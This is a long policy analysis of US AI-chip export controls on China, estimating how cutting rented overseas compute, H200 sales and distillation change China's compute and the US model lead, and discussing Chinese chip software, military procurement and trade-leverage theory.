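Official-sounding totals can be harder to use. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a forecast of 2,576.5 exaflops (billions of billions of calculations a second) for the year, but doesn't specify how many bits the numbers in those calculations have. The total would equal about 1.3 million H100s if they are 8-bit numbers, or 2.6 million if they are 16-bit.

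### What losing rented chips would cost

Compute delay is how much later China reaches a given level of compute because of a restriction. For a simple example using IFP's figures, suppose that at the end of October 2026 Chinese companies lose access to every chip they rent abroad.

| Millions of H100-equivalents | End of October 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total with renting | 4.6 | 8.8 |
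| Rented abroad | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Total without renting | 3.6 | 6.0 |

Without renting, China adds 2.4 million in 14 months, or about 170,000 a month. It has to make up 1 million to get back to 4.6 million:

1,000,000 ÷ 170,000 ≈ 6 months

The delay then grows, because IFP expected rented compute to increase faster than the rest of China's compute. China would reach 6.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, about nine months later than it otherwise would have.

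This example assumes that the cut-off is immediate and complete, that compute grows by the same amount each month, and that Chinese companies find no replacement. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If Beijing immediately admitted the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, China would be only 400,000 short of its old total and could make that up in a little over two months.

ChinaTalk's more careful model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, since training a leading model takes large clusters, and it allows for licences, exemptions and smuggling. Rented chips make up about a third of China's compute in such clusters. In the model, each additional tenth of rented compute that the November rule stops delays China by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, a delay of six months, the figure in the article's title, would require stopping roughly half of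 the renting.

The rule could stop a much smaller share. It exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows. The company that runs the two largest sites in Johor gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which is probably TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to ChinaTalk. McGuire warns that a broad reading of the exemption would create a huge loophole. Enforcement is also uncertain. The US government has confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

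### Months of compute and months of model lead

A six-month delay in compute probably sets Chinese models back by less than six months in capability, according to ChinaTalk, whose model measures only compute.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. IFP's latest figure is about 6.5 months. Other measures give different results. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that people comparing answers in March rated the two countries' best models within about 3% of each other, but that a later US–UK assessment found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

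IFP expects America's 16-fold advantage in training compute to give it a 13-month lead. Training compute usually grows about 4.2 times a year, so a 16-fold increase takes almost two years. The lead can be shorter than that because a lab with less compute can still use newer algorithms to match what a leading lab built a year earlier, with less hardware. The 13-month estimate fits the growth in compute if better algorithms also make training about three times as efficient each year.

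The same figures give a rough way to turn a change in China's compute into a change in the model gap:

change in lead = 13 months × log(compute before ÷ compute after) ÷ log(16)

If China lost all its rented chips now, its compute would fall from 4.6 to 3.6 million, and the American lead would grow by a little over one month. At the end of 2027, its compute would fall from 8.8 to 6.0 million, and the lead would grow by almost two months. The delays in compute were longer, at six and nine months, because a country's stock of chips grows much more slowly than the combined effect of larger training runs and better algorithms.

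Compute delay is the better measure, though, of how widely China can deploy AI. A copied model needs as much compute to run as an original, so a compute shortage limits how many people and companies China can serve even when its models are good.

### How much of the gap export controls explain

Chinese companies also have less money. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025, and tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for them. Together, these figures imply that American companies got about 6.4 times as much new compute that year. Without the higher price, the ratio would still be about four to one. By the formula above, the price difference adds about two months to the American lead.

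Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that capital, as well as compute, constrains China's AI industry.

But Chinese companies might have spent much more if they could have bought what they wanted. Their requests for 3.4 million advanced chips between December 2025 and May 2026 suggest that the largest companies had money for hardware they couldn't get. A start-up such as Zhipu may be short of both money and hardware.

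### Distillation

The actual gap is 6.5 months, half the predicted 13, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That would cut a 16-fold disadvantage to a fourfold one, which would halve the predicted gap.

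The think tank CNAS (2026) gives two reasons why distillation saves so much compute. American servers generate the answers, which leaves the copier's own chips free for other uses. And once one Chinese developer has improved its model this way, others can distil from that model.

IFP infers the 6.5 months by subtracting the observed gap from the predicted one, so any error in the prediction carries over into the estimate for distillation. Estimates of China's compute easily differ by a factor of two. If the American advantage were eightfold instead of 16-fold, the lead predicted from compute would be just under 10 months, and distillation would explain only about three months. Chinese researchers' own improvements could also account for some of the difference between the predicted and observed gaps.

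The evidence that copying is common comes largely from the companies whose models are copied. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, though it can also see the traffic. Moonshot says Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

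### The H200 forecast and the sales that followed

The day before Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) forecast how such sales could change the amount of AI compute the US would gain from chips made in 2026, compared with China.

| Scenario | US gain as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 to 49 |
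| Unlimited H200 exports, 8-bit calculations | 1.3 to 4.0 |
| Unlimited H200 exports, US companies also use 4-bit calculations | 2.1 to 6.7 |

The last two rows come from the body of IFP's report. Its summary combines them into a single range of 1.2 to 6.7, with a low end slightly worse for the United States. One sentence in the body applies the 4-bit assumption to both ranges, but that must be a slip. Blackwell chips have 4-bit hardware and H200s don't, so the American advantage is larger when companies use 4-bit calculations.

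Much of the spread in the estimates depends on how many H200s China would buy and whether making them would use up factory capacity for American companies' Blackwells. IFP assumed that Beijing might contribute up to $15 billion in subsidies. It calculated that a Chinese lab could use H200s to build a training cluster as powerful as an American one for about 50% more money, so the chip's age would raise China's costs without ruling out frontier training.

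The forecast covers only one year's new chips. America's advantage in total compute would have shrunk less, because America already had far more chips installed.

IFP expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in significant volumes because China had no competing chip and had not restricted imports. The companies wanted the chips, but Beijing let in so few of those Washington had approved that the forecast was never really tested.

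ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have avoided the need for permission to import the chips into China. ChinaTalk reports that BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. Approval would have added about as much compute as China's entire rented supply.

### Comparing the policies in months

We can compare the policies on one scale using IFP's relationship between compute and lead. In the table, we assume that training compute changes in proportion to total compute and that American compute stays the same.

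| Change | China's compute (millions) | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| All renting ends in October 2026 | 4.6 to 3.6 | About 1 month longer |
| All renting has ended, at the end of 2027 | 8.8 to 6.0 | Almost 2 months longer |
| The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong enter China | 4.6 to 5.2 | About half a month shorter |
| China gets 3 million H200s | 4.6 to 7.6 | A little over 2 months shorter |
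| Distillation ends | No change | Up to 6.5 months longer |

On these numbers, stopping distillation would extend the American lead more than any of the hardware decisions. Ending all renting would add less than two months to today's 6.5-month lead, but stopping distillation as well would bring the lead to about 15 months. Anthropic's projected lead of 12 to 24 months also depends on stopping distillation.

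The hardware effects could be larger than the table shows. Rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests, because they are in large clusters and include Blackwells. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that four Chinese labs had used Blackwells for six leading models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a report from a Chinese AI conference, says that frontier training still relies largely on such hardware abroad. If AI systems begin to do much of the research, a lab with less compute would also make slower progress on algorithms, which the formula treats as equally available to both sides.

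It is also unclear how many months' lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead America needed to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

### First effects of the November 2026 rule

Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so when The Business Times published *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* later that month. One unnamed source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with about 3 trillion for GLM-5.5. Zhipu claims that GLM-5.4 performs as well as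 models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

The rule probably has not caused much of the delay so far, because data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February to get licences. Any effect in November would have come from suppliers acting early.

Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent early in the month, before BIS had published the rule, after American officials expressed concern. Korea JoongAng Daily cites a report that Moonshot has abandoned a $150 million deal for data-centre capacity in Indonesia. Nvidia's distributors have reportedly told customers that they won't sell chips to anyone who rents any amount of compute to Chinese companies. If the distributors hold to this, they will restrict access more than the rule does, since it allows small amounts without a licence.

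Losing access to overseas compute may slow Moonshot more than any other Chinese lab. Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers providers abroad, according to a person with knowledge of its operations. That person says the company expects the time between major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and that capacity inside China couldn't make up the difference. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so the loss would delay K4 from around January 2027 to the middle of that year or later.

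This delay is much longer than the one or two months estimated for China as a whole, but both can be right because the effect varies by lab. By the same formula, a lab that lost three-quarters of its compute would fall back 6.5 months, while a lab that trains in China might lose nothing. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has already stepped up its efforts to rent compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

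Alibaba also relies heavily on Nvidia chips abroad, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Lin interviewed. No reports of a delayed Alibaba model have appeared yet. The company has its own chip subsidiary and far more money than Moonshot, so it should find replacements more easily. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. Chan, whom Lin also quotes, expects developers that have already adapted to Chinese hardware to have a head start. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

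The new rule and the safeguards against distillation arrived close together, so their effects will be hard to separate. Chan suggests comparing delays in new flagship models with delays in the smaller updates between them. Developers use copied answers mostly in post-training, when they refine an existing model, so better safeguards should first slow the smaller updates. The loss of rented chips should mainly slow pretraining, the long and expensive run that gives a new flagship its basic abilities. If Moonshot keeps improving K3 on schedule but K4 is late, the shortage of compute is more likely the cause.

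## How each option changes the direction of China's AI

A chip shortage can change what kind of AI China builds, as well as how quickly. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. He said China is therefore running several AI races at once: to make models cheaper to run, to get more people using them, and to put AI into machines. He attributed this to a lack of compute and capital, and to Beijing's own priorities. Of these, American chip sales would mainly change the supply of compute.

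Bresnick, by contrast, says China's goal is to lead the world in AI by 2030 and that its chip shortage is the most significant threat to that goal. If China mainly wanted cheap models and robots, the shortage would matter much less. Chan himself notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI. Chinese companies also asked for 3.4 million advanced American chips in about six months, which suggests they are interested in frontier AI. Chan's description probably fits the government better than it fits the leading labs.

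### More efficient models

American labs also try to make their models efficient, but Chan says efficiency is much more central to Chinese research, "largely out of necessity". *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, shows how they worked around a restricted chip. They trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. To comply with US rules, Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between chips in the same machine from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second.

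V3 is a "mixture of experts" model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only 37 billion for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips constantly send tokens to one another. Even on the H800, the links inside a machine are about four times as fast as the network between machines. DeepSeek reduced the traffic on that slower network as follows:

1. Each expert layer has 256 specialised experts. In the paper's example, engineers spread them over eight machines, with 32 on each.
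2. The model picks eight of these experts for each token. If they are on eight different machines, the system sends the token over the slow network eight times.
3. If several of the chosen experts are on the same machine, the token crosses the network once, and the chips inside pass it along over their faster links.
4. DeepSeek therefore made the model choose experts from no more than four machines, so each token needs at most four trips over the network.

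Eight experts picked at random would be on about five of the eight machines on average, so the typical saving is probably closer to a third than to a half. But the model sometimes can't use an expert it would otherwise have used.

Export controls explain only part of this design. They led Nvidia to slow the links inside each machine, but the four-machine limit reduces traffic between machines and would also have done so on unrestricted H100s. DeepSeek responded more directly to the controls by avoiding tensor parallelism in training, because this method, which splits single calculations among several chips, relies heavily on the slowed links.

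DeepSeek later found a way to drop the four-machine limit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a schedule that handles the experts in small groups. While the chips calculate with one group, the network carries the tokens for the next. Sending the tokens takes less time than the calculations, so faster links would add little. DeepSeek's engineers tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips. With a million tokens of text, V4 also needs 27% of the calculations per new token that V3.2 needed, and a tenth of the memory for storing the text already processed.

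Chip shortages have a similar effect outside China. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, studied a Tencent model trained on H20s and noted that American university labs short of chips use similar tricks to save computing power. Some of Tencent's tools came from American companies, including a number format from Google and training software from Microsoft. Chinese companies would have to economise even if Washington put no limits on chip sales, because they have less money than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Chan.

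Export controls therefore probably increased China's efforts to make models efficient but didn't start them. Chinese labs would keep using their efficiency methods if American chips returned, so a chip sold to them after years of controls would be more useful to them than the same chip in 2022.

### Open models

Many Chinese labs release open models. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. American companies mostly keep their best models closed and earn far more from them.

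A lab that is short of chips has a reason to release its models openly, since users then supply their own hardware. If Chinese labs had enough chips to serve customers around the world, more of them might keep their best models closed and charge for access. That is plausible, but it is a guess about a policy nobody has tried since 2022. Labs also have other reasons to release open models. Chan presents openness mainly as a way to win users, and Meta released its Llama models openly without being cut off from Nvidia. Google and OpenAI have released some open models too.

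If denying China AI hardware encourages its labs to release their models openly, it could spread Chinese AI more widely even while it slows the labs down. This matters for safety because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can train away its safeguards.

### Applications and robots

China would probably have done most of its work on applied AI and robotics even with American chips. Its national AI plan of 2017 already aimed to put AI into manufacturing, healthcare and government services, five years before Washington restricted AI chips. Robots also suit a country that makes so many batteries, sensors and electric cars. Chan reports that the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that robotics is a key target for a new $138 billion state investment fund. Local governments have helped set up labs where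 people operate robots to produce training data.

Denial may still shift the balance towards applications, because it hinders them less. After the November 2026 rule on remote access, AFP's *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quoted the Shanghai investor Bob Chen, who called the combined effect of the chip restrictions and the American measures against distillation a "total lockdown" in the short term. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, told AFP that companies putting AI into their products had barely noticed. Few of them train their own models, he said, and those that do don't need very powerful chips. If that is typical, denial slows the development of China's most capable models much more than the use of AI in its factories or police cameras.

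### Software for Chinese chips

Denial has probably changed Chinese labs' software more than any other part of their work. Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has adapted its programs to Huawei's chips, and that Huawei engineers work in DeepSeek's offices and take its advice on how future chips should calculate and move data. On 30 September DeepSeek released libraries that handle arithmetic and communication on Huawei's Ascend chips. On the same day, TileLang, a language for writing kernels that run on several makers' chips, gained support for the Ascend 950. UDN's *DeepSeek工程師參與華為晶片設計 訓練環節徹底「去輝達化」* reports that every TileLang kernel DeepSeek uses in training now has a fast Ascend version.

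Training a leading model on these chips is still mostly a plan. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training usually needs much less compute than pretraining. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote at the time that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its V5 model on Ascend chips, which would be a harder test (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, expects this to happen in 2027. Exame cautions that DeepSeek measured its communication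 library on an experimental system that engineers had tuned by hand, so the results don't show how well a full training run would go.

Other labs are making the same move. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips. Chan says the controls pushed Chinese labs to work with Chinese chipmakers and form a "closed AI development loop" without American technology.

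Just Security questions whether continued sales would have prevented this. Developers can write their own software for American chips now and replace the chips later, and Google moved its AI from Nvidia's chips to its own without government pressure. TileLang helps labs prepare to switch while they still use Nvidia chips. But labs would have less reason to complete the switch quickly if sales were unrestricted. UDN reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that training the next models on Chinese chips is among his highest priorities, which would be much less urgent if he could buy as many Nvidia chips as he wanted.

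### Who gets the scarce chips

In a shortage, whoever allocates chips influences who can build a leading model. Huawei reportedly plans to give DeepSeek most of its output of the Ascend 960DT, a chip due in early 2027. DonanımHaber's *DeepSeek, Huawei'nin yapay zekâ çiplerinin tasarımına katkıda bulunuyor*, citing Bloomberg, says DeepSeek also plans to use at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one data centre. That is at least half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. Chinese officials, meanwhile, decide which companies may import H200s.

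Unrestricted access to American chips wouldn't spread compute evenly either, because the richest companies would still buy the most. But allocation would depend more on money and less on Huawei and Chinese officials, so a start-up with good investors could buy chips too.

A lab that relies on Huawei for chips and on officials for import permits has a strong reason to do what Beijing asks. Beijing could use that influence to impose safety rules, which would be easier to enforce with fewer large labs. Beijing could also steer the labs towards military work.

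### What the Chinese military does with American chips

Chinese military units have tried to buy American chips before and after US export controls. Costello (2026), an analyst at the business-intelligence firm WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found 374 companies involved in the trade. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, units and academies of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half of the requests were for the A100 and A800, which Washington has since banned from sale to China. The buyers included groups working on simulated nuclear explosions, war games and cyber operations, and one unit wanted A100 servers to crack passwords, as Thubron reports in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export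 controls, report claims*.

Procurement records show what the military wanted to buy, which it did not always get. WireScreen also found failed tenders and suppliers that had run out of chips, so the controls did cause some trouble.

The quantities purchased are small. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reviewed 26 records from that year, several of them from Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on a US blacklist since 2001. The first two rows of the table show the university's purchases.

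| Buyer | Chips | Price in yuan | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management school | 2 H200s, bought | 874,700 | Not given |
| Cybersecurity school | Two servers with 8 H200s each, rented for seven months | 882,700 | Adapting and training AI models |
| A university institute | At least 24 A100s, rented | 375,000 | Simulating structures and fluids |

The records contain little information about where the chips came from. The cybersecurity school signed its contracts in January 2026, and Nvidia had sold no H200s to China under the new licensing rule by late February, so Washington had almost certainly not approved the sale of these chips to China.

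If each of the 540 PLA requests had been for an eight-chip server and all had succeeded, the military would have obtained 4,320 chips, less than 0.1% of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies could use in October 2026. Export controls can make such purchases slower and more expensive, but they can't realistically stop a buyer who needs eight chips in a country where smugglers have brought in hundreds of thousands.

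Nvidia draws a different conclusion from the small numbers. Its spokesman said that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) quotes the company as saying that China has "millions of domestic chips, more than enough for every military use". The 100,000 figure applies to training a leading model from scratch, which the PLA doesn't need to do. Analysts cited by Thubron warn that a single laboratory's worth of chips can help adapt an open model for cyber operations or autonomous weapons. Nvidia may be right that China's domestic chips are enough for many military uses, but that claim also weakens the case for selling China more.

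The PLA's other requests suggest it is mostly experimenting. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 public PLA requests for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once, and others were for help choosing targets or making deepfakes. The study couldn't include classified projects, which may be larger.

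Bresnick separates military uses of AI by how much compute they need. Recognising objects in images often works without advanced chips, so tighter controls would do little to stop a drone from identifying a tank. Combining data from many sensors and running large language models for commanders takes much more compute, so a shortage could limit how widely the PLA uses such systems, though in a war Beijing could presumably take over civilian data centres.

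American chips also help the PLA indirectly. DeepSeek's models, trained on American hardware, appear repeatedly in PLA procurement documents. *Silicon Twist*, from Georgetown's CSET, explains that the military often buys ready-made AI from companies and universities that buy American chips, so a ban on sales to military customers doesn't prevent this. Denying chips to the whole country would slow the commercial models that the PLA adopts. But on the estimates above, ending all of China's chip rental abroad would delay those models by only one or two months, which is short compared with the time an army needs to test a system and train people to use it. The stronger military argument for denial is that it would reduce China's total compute, and so limit how many systems China could run at once.

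### Whether a Chinese stack would spread abroad

Jensen Huang fears that denying China American chips will lead it to export a full stack, from chips to models. Chinese models have already spread abroad, and Chan says developers from Japan to Africa build on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Chan also says Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their cloud services in emerging markets. But a country can use a Chinese model without buying a Chinese chip. DeepSeek's V4 engineers released only the version of their new method for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, with their paper.

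For now China has few chips to export, since Huawei makes less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia. Each Ascend chip that goes to Malaysia or Kenya is one that a Chinese lab doesn't get. Beijing might still send some abroad to win over a government, but it can't supply much of the world market while its own companies are short. As Chris McGuire argues, selling American chips to China would free some of Huawei's chips for export.

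Huang's fear is more plausible for the 2030s. If Chinese factories someday make more chips than China needs, Huawei could offer the surplus to countries where developers already use Chinese models, and the software DeepSeek is publishing would make it easier for those developers to switch to Huawei's chips. Denying China American chips makes that outcome more likely because it gives Chinese labs a reason to write the software.

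### Safety testing

A chip shortage could raise or lower spending on safety tests. A lab with little compute might skip tests to train its next model, or release a model early because it is behind. It might also train fewer models and have more time to test each one. Testing mostly means running a finished model many times, which Chinese chips can already do, so a shortage of Nvidia chips is not a strong technical reason to skip it.

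There is evidence that Chinese labs do less safety testing than American ones. Few Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* has sections on the model's Chinese writing, web search, office work and coding, but none on safety. DeepSeek may have run safety tests without publishing them. American and Chinese labs also differ in money, customers and regulation, so comparing them can't show the effect of the chip shortage.

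There appears to be no direct evidence on whether chip scarcity raises or lowers spending on safety tests. A better comparison would follow the same Chinese labs as their access to chips changes. If Moonshot loses its rented chips in 2027 while Alibaba keeps enough of its own, researchers could compare how much testing each company does before and after. For that, both companies would have to disclose how many safety staff they have and how much compute they use for testing.

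## Whether dependence can be used as leverage

A supplier has leverage if it can change a customer's behavior by threatening to cut off something the customer needs. Supporters of selling American chips to China count this leverage as a benefit of China's dependence. It makes the world safer only if China still needs the hardware when Washington makes the threat, and Washington uses the threat for something that matters to safety.

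### Theories of trade as power

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the classic theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Every state controls its own borders, so it can interrupt trade or threaten to. The threat is strongest against a partner that does much of its trade with that state and can't easily switch to other trading partners.

*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) examines 45 government decisions to put pressure on another country through trade. The country that started the pressure had the stronger trading position in 32 of 36 cases. A country that retaliated had the stronger position in only 3 of 9, so a weaker position doesn't reliably stop a government from retaliating. These figures don't measure how often the pressure works.

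In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman criticised his own theory for comparing how much each country could hurt the other while neglecting how much each cared about the outcome. A weaker country may want its freedom more than the stronger one wants to dominate it. It can also concentrate on one or two powerful partners, while the stronger country divides its attention among many. China, which has pursued chip independence since at least 2006, fits this description. American officials have been less united. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict one buyer of Nvidia chips (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access*, 2026).

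In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) applied the theory to networks rather than pairs of countries. Money, data and goods tend to flow through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). To do either, the state also needs suitable laws and institutions at home. In their account, the United States can collect information from internet companies but lacks the institutions to demand that other countries be cut off from the internet. It can both monitor the messaging system that banks use for transfers and cut others off from it, as long as its allies agree.

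AI hardware is closer to the banking case. Nvidia is under American jurisdiction, but TSMC and ASML are not, so Washington needs either the consent of the Taiwanese and Dutch governments or a rule that applies abroad. The November 2026 rule on remote access uses both effects, because BIS can refuse a licence and foreign data centres must identify their customers.

### Why a customer might leave

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, ask what customers do when they see coercion coming. Their model has one dominant supplier country and many customer countries, which act in this order:

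1. Each customer's government decides how far its companies may use the foreign supplier and how much to subsidise a home alternative.
2. The supplier country tells each foreign company what it must pay or do to keep access.
3. The company accepts if this leaves it at least as well off as losing access would.
4. Companies produce and sell their goods.

Suppose a company earns 100 with access to a foreign supplier and would earn 60 without it. The supplier's country can demand up to 40, in money or political favours, before the company would do better without access. Its leverage is this gap of 40, so the country gains both by improving its own product and by keeping the alternative poor.

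The customer's government cares about the 60 because that is all its company will keep. It also knows that a home alternative gets better as more companies use it. If its companies had used only the alternative from the start, they might earn 75, so the government does best by keeping the foreign product out. In the basic model, every customer country does this, and the supplier loses all its power.

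The supplier can do better by promising restraint. If it binds itself to take only a tenth of the company's earnings, the company keeps 90 instead of 75, and the supplier collects 10 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues see this as a reason for a dominant country to accept international rules, even rules that bind nobody else. But customers have to believe the promise, and Clayton and colleagues note that Trump and Xi have both used economic threats on a much larger scale than their predecessors.

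Clayton and colleagues describe the complete break as an extreme outcome. In their more general model, customers rely less on the supplier but don't necessarily leave it. The basic model is about financial services such as payment systems, which resemble CUDA because they become more useful as more people join. But a country can build a payment system without lithography machines. A supplier of payment services also doesn't mind if its customers use more of them, but when the United States makes China more dependent by selling it chips, it gives China more compute.

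A supplier's leverage over its customers rises steeply as it approaches full control of a market. If its share falls from 95% to 85%, the amount customers can get elsewhere triples from 5% to 15% of the market, which may be enough for their essential work. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese-designed chips to provide about 35% of China's compute by the end of 2027. At that level, the United States would already have lost the near-total control that makes a threat to cut off supply strongest, except perhaps over the training of leading models.

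### When self-supply pays

A simple condition captures the customer's decision. It gains by investing in self-supply when

chance of a cut-off × loss from a cut-off > cost of self-supply

With a 30% chance and a loss of 100, any programme that costs less than 30 pays.

The customer's option to build its own supply also limits what the supplier can demand. A customer facing a 30% chance of losing 100 would give up to 30 to remove the threat, but no more than 20 if it could build its own supply for 20. A threat credible enough to win a large concession therefore also gives the customer reason to spend heavily on its own supply. The supplier could remove that reason by promising never to cut the customer off, but then the customer would have no reason to concede anything.

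Some of the complications of real programmes favour building. A 5% chance of a cut-off each year adds up to about a 40% chance over ten years. A programme can also have other benefits, such as exports, jobs and a secure supply for the army. If these benefits are worth more than the programme costs, the customer will build even if it expects no cut-off. People who think Beijing would pursue self-supply whatever Washington did are in effect saying that China is in this position.

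Other complications favour the supplier. A home-made substitute may be poor. If it reduced the loss from 100 to 40, it would save only 60, and at a 30% chance of a cut-off the customer should pay no more than 18 for it. The supplier can also make self-supply more expensive. If a programme that prevents the full loss of 100 costs 25, it is worth buying once the chance of a cut-off exceeds 25%. If the supplier withholds chipmaking tools and the cost rises to 50, the customer should wait until the chance exceeds 50%. The supplier therefore keeps the most leverage by selling chips while withholding the tools to make them.

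By the Heritage Foundation's count, China has spent more than $150 billion on chip independence since 2014. If that spending bought full independence, and Beijing put the chance of a cut-off at 30%, the spending would pay for itself as long as a cut-off would cost China more than $500 billion.

A customer also needs years to build its own hardware, and until then it is vulnerable to a cutoff. The supplier can use this as leverage, but it should probably threaten a cutoff only for one important demand, because threats over small ones give the customer a reason to start building.

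Washington could also tie the threat of a cut-off to a particular act, for example by promising to keep selling chips unless China broke an agreed limit on training AI. If the Chinese government meant to keep the agreement and trusted Washington not to add conditions later, it would see little risk of a cut-off. Suppliers of reactor fuel set similar conditions.

### Chips and minerals in the talks of 2025 and 2026

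The United States depends on China too. China mines and processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside motors and many weapons. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export several rare earths and the magnets made from them. In July Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals.

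Something similar happened that autumn. On 29 September a BIS regulation called the Affiliates Rule extended American restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on certain US blacklists, to stop the listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi agreed a truce at the end of the month, and in November the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

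| Date | What Washington did | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Reportedly easier access to minerals, and a promised 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales |
| November 2025 | Suspended the Affiliates Rule | A pause in Chinese mineral controls, as part of a wider truce |
| December 2025 | Offered the H200 | A promised 25% fee, on chips that Beijing mostly kept out |
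| November 2026 | Restricted renting abroad | A Chinese threat of countermeasures |

The American seller pays the revenue shares, so they are not Chinese concessions, though the seller may pass some of the cost on. The minerals were worth having, but Washington gave up controls to regain access that American companies had before China restricted them. Accounts of these deals mention no Chinese promise about AI safety or military AI.

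Chris McGuire had expected the United States to come out ahead in such a contest. ChinaTalk introduced its autumn 2025 interview with him by saying America had "escalation dominance" in a trade war, roughly the ability to do more damage than its opponent at every step. The introduction also stressed the importance of the Affiliates Rule, which Washington gave up weeks later. This suggests that the American government was less willing to put up with damage to its own side, though McGuire may still have been right about which country could do more damage.

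The threat to cut off magnets is also more immediate than the threat to cut off chips. A carmaker needs new magnets for every car, so it may have to stop production within weeks of losing its supply, while a Chinese data centre can keep running its Nvidia chips for years after sales end.

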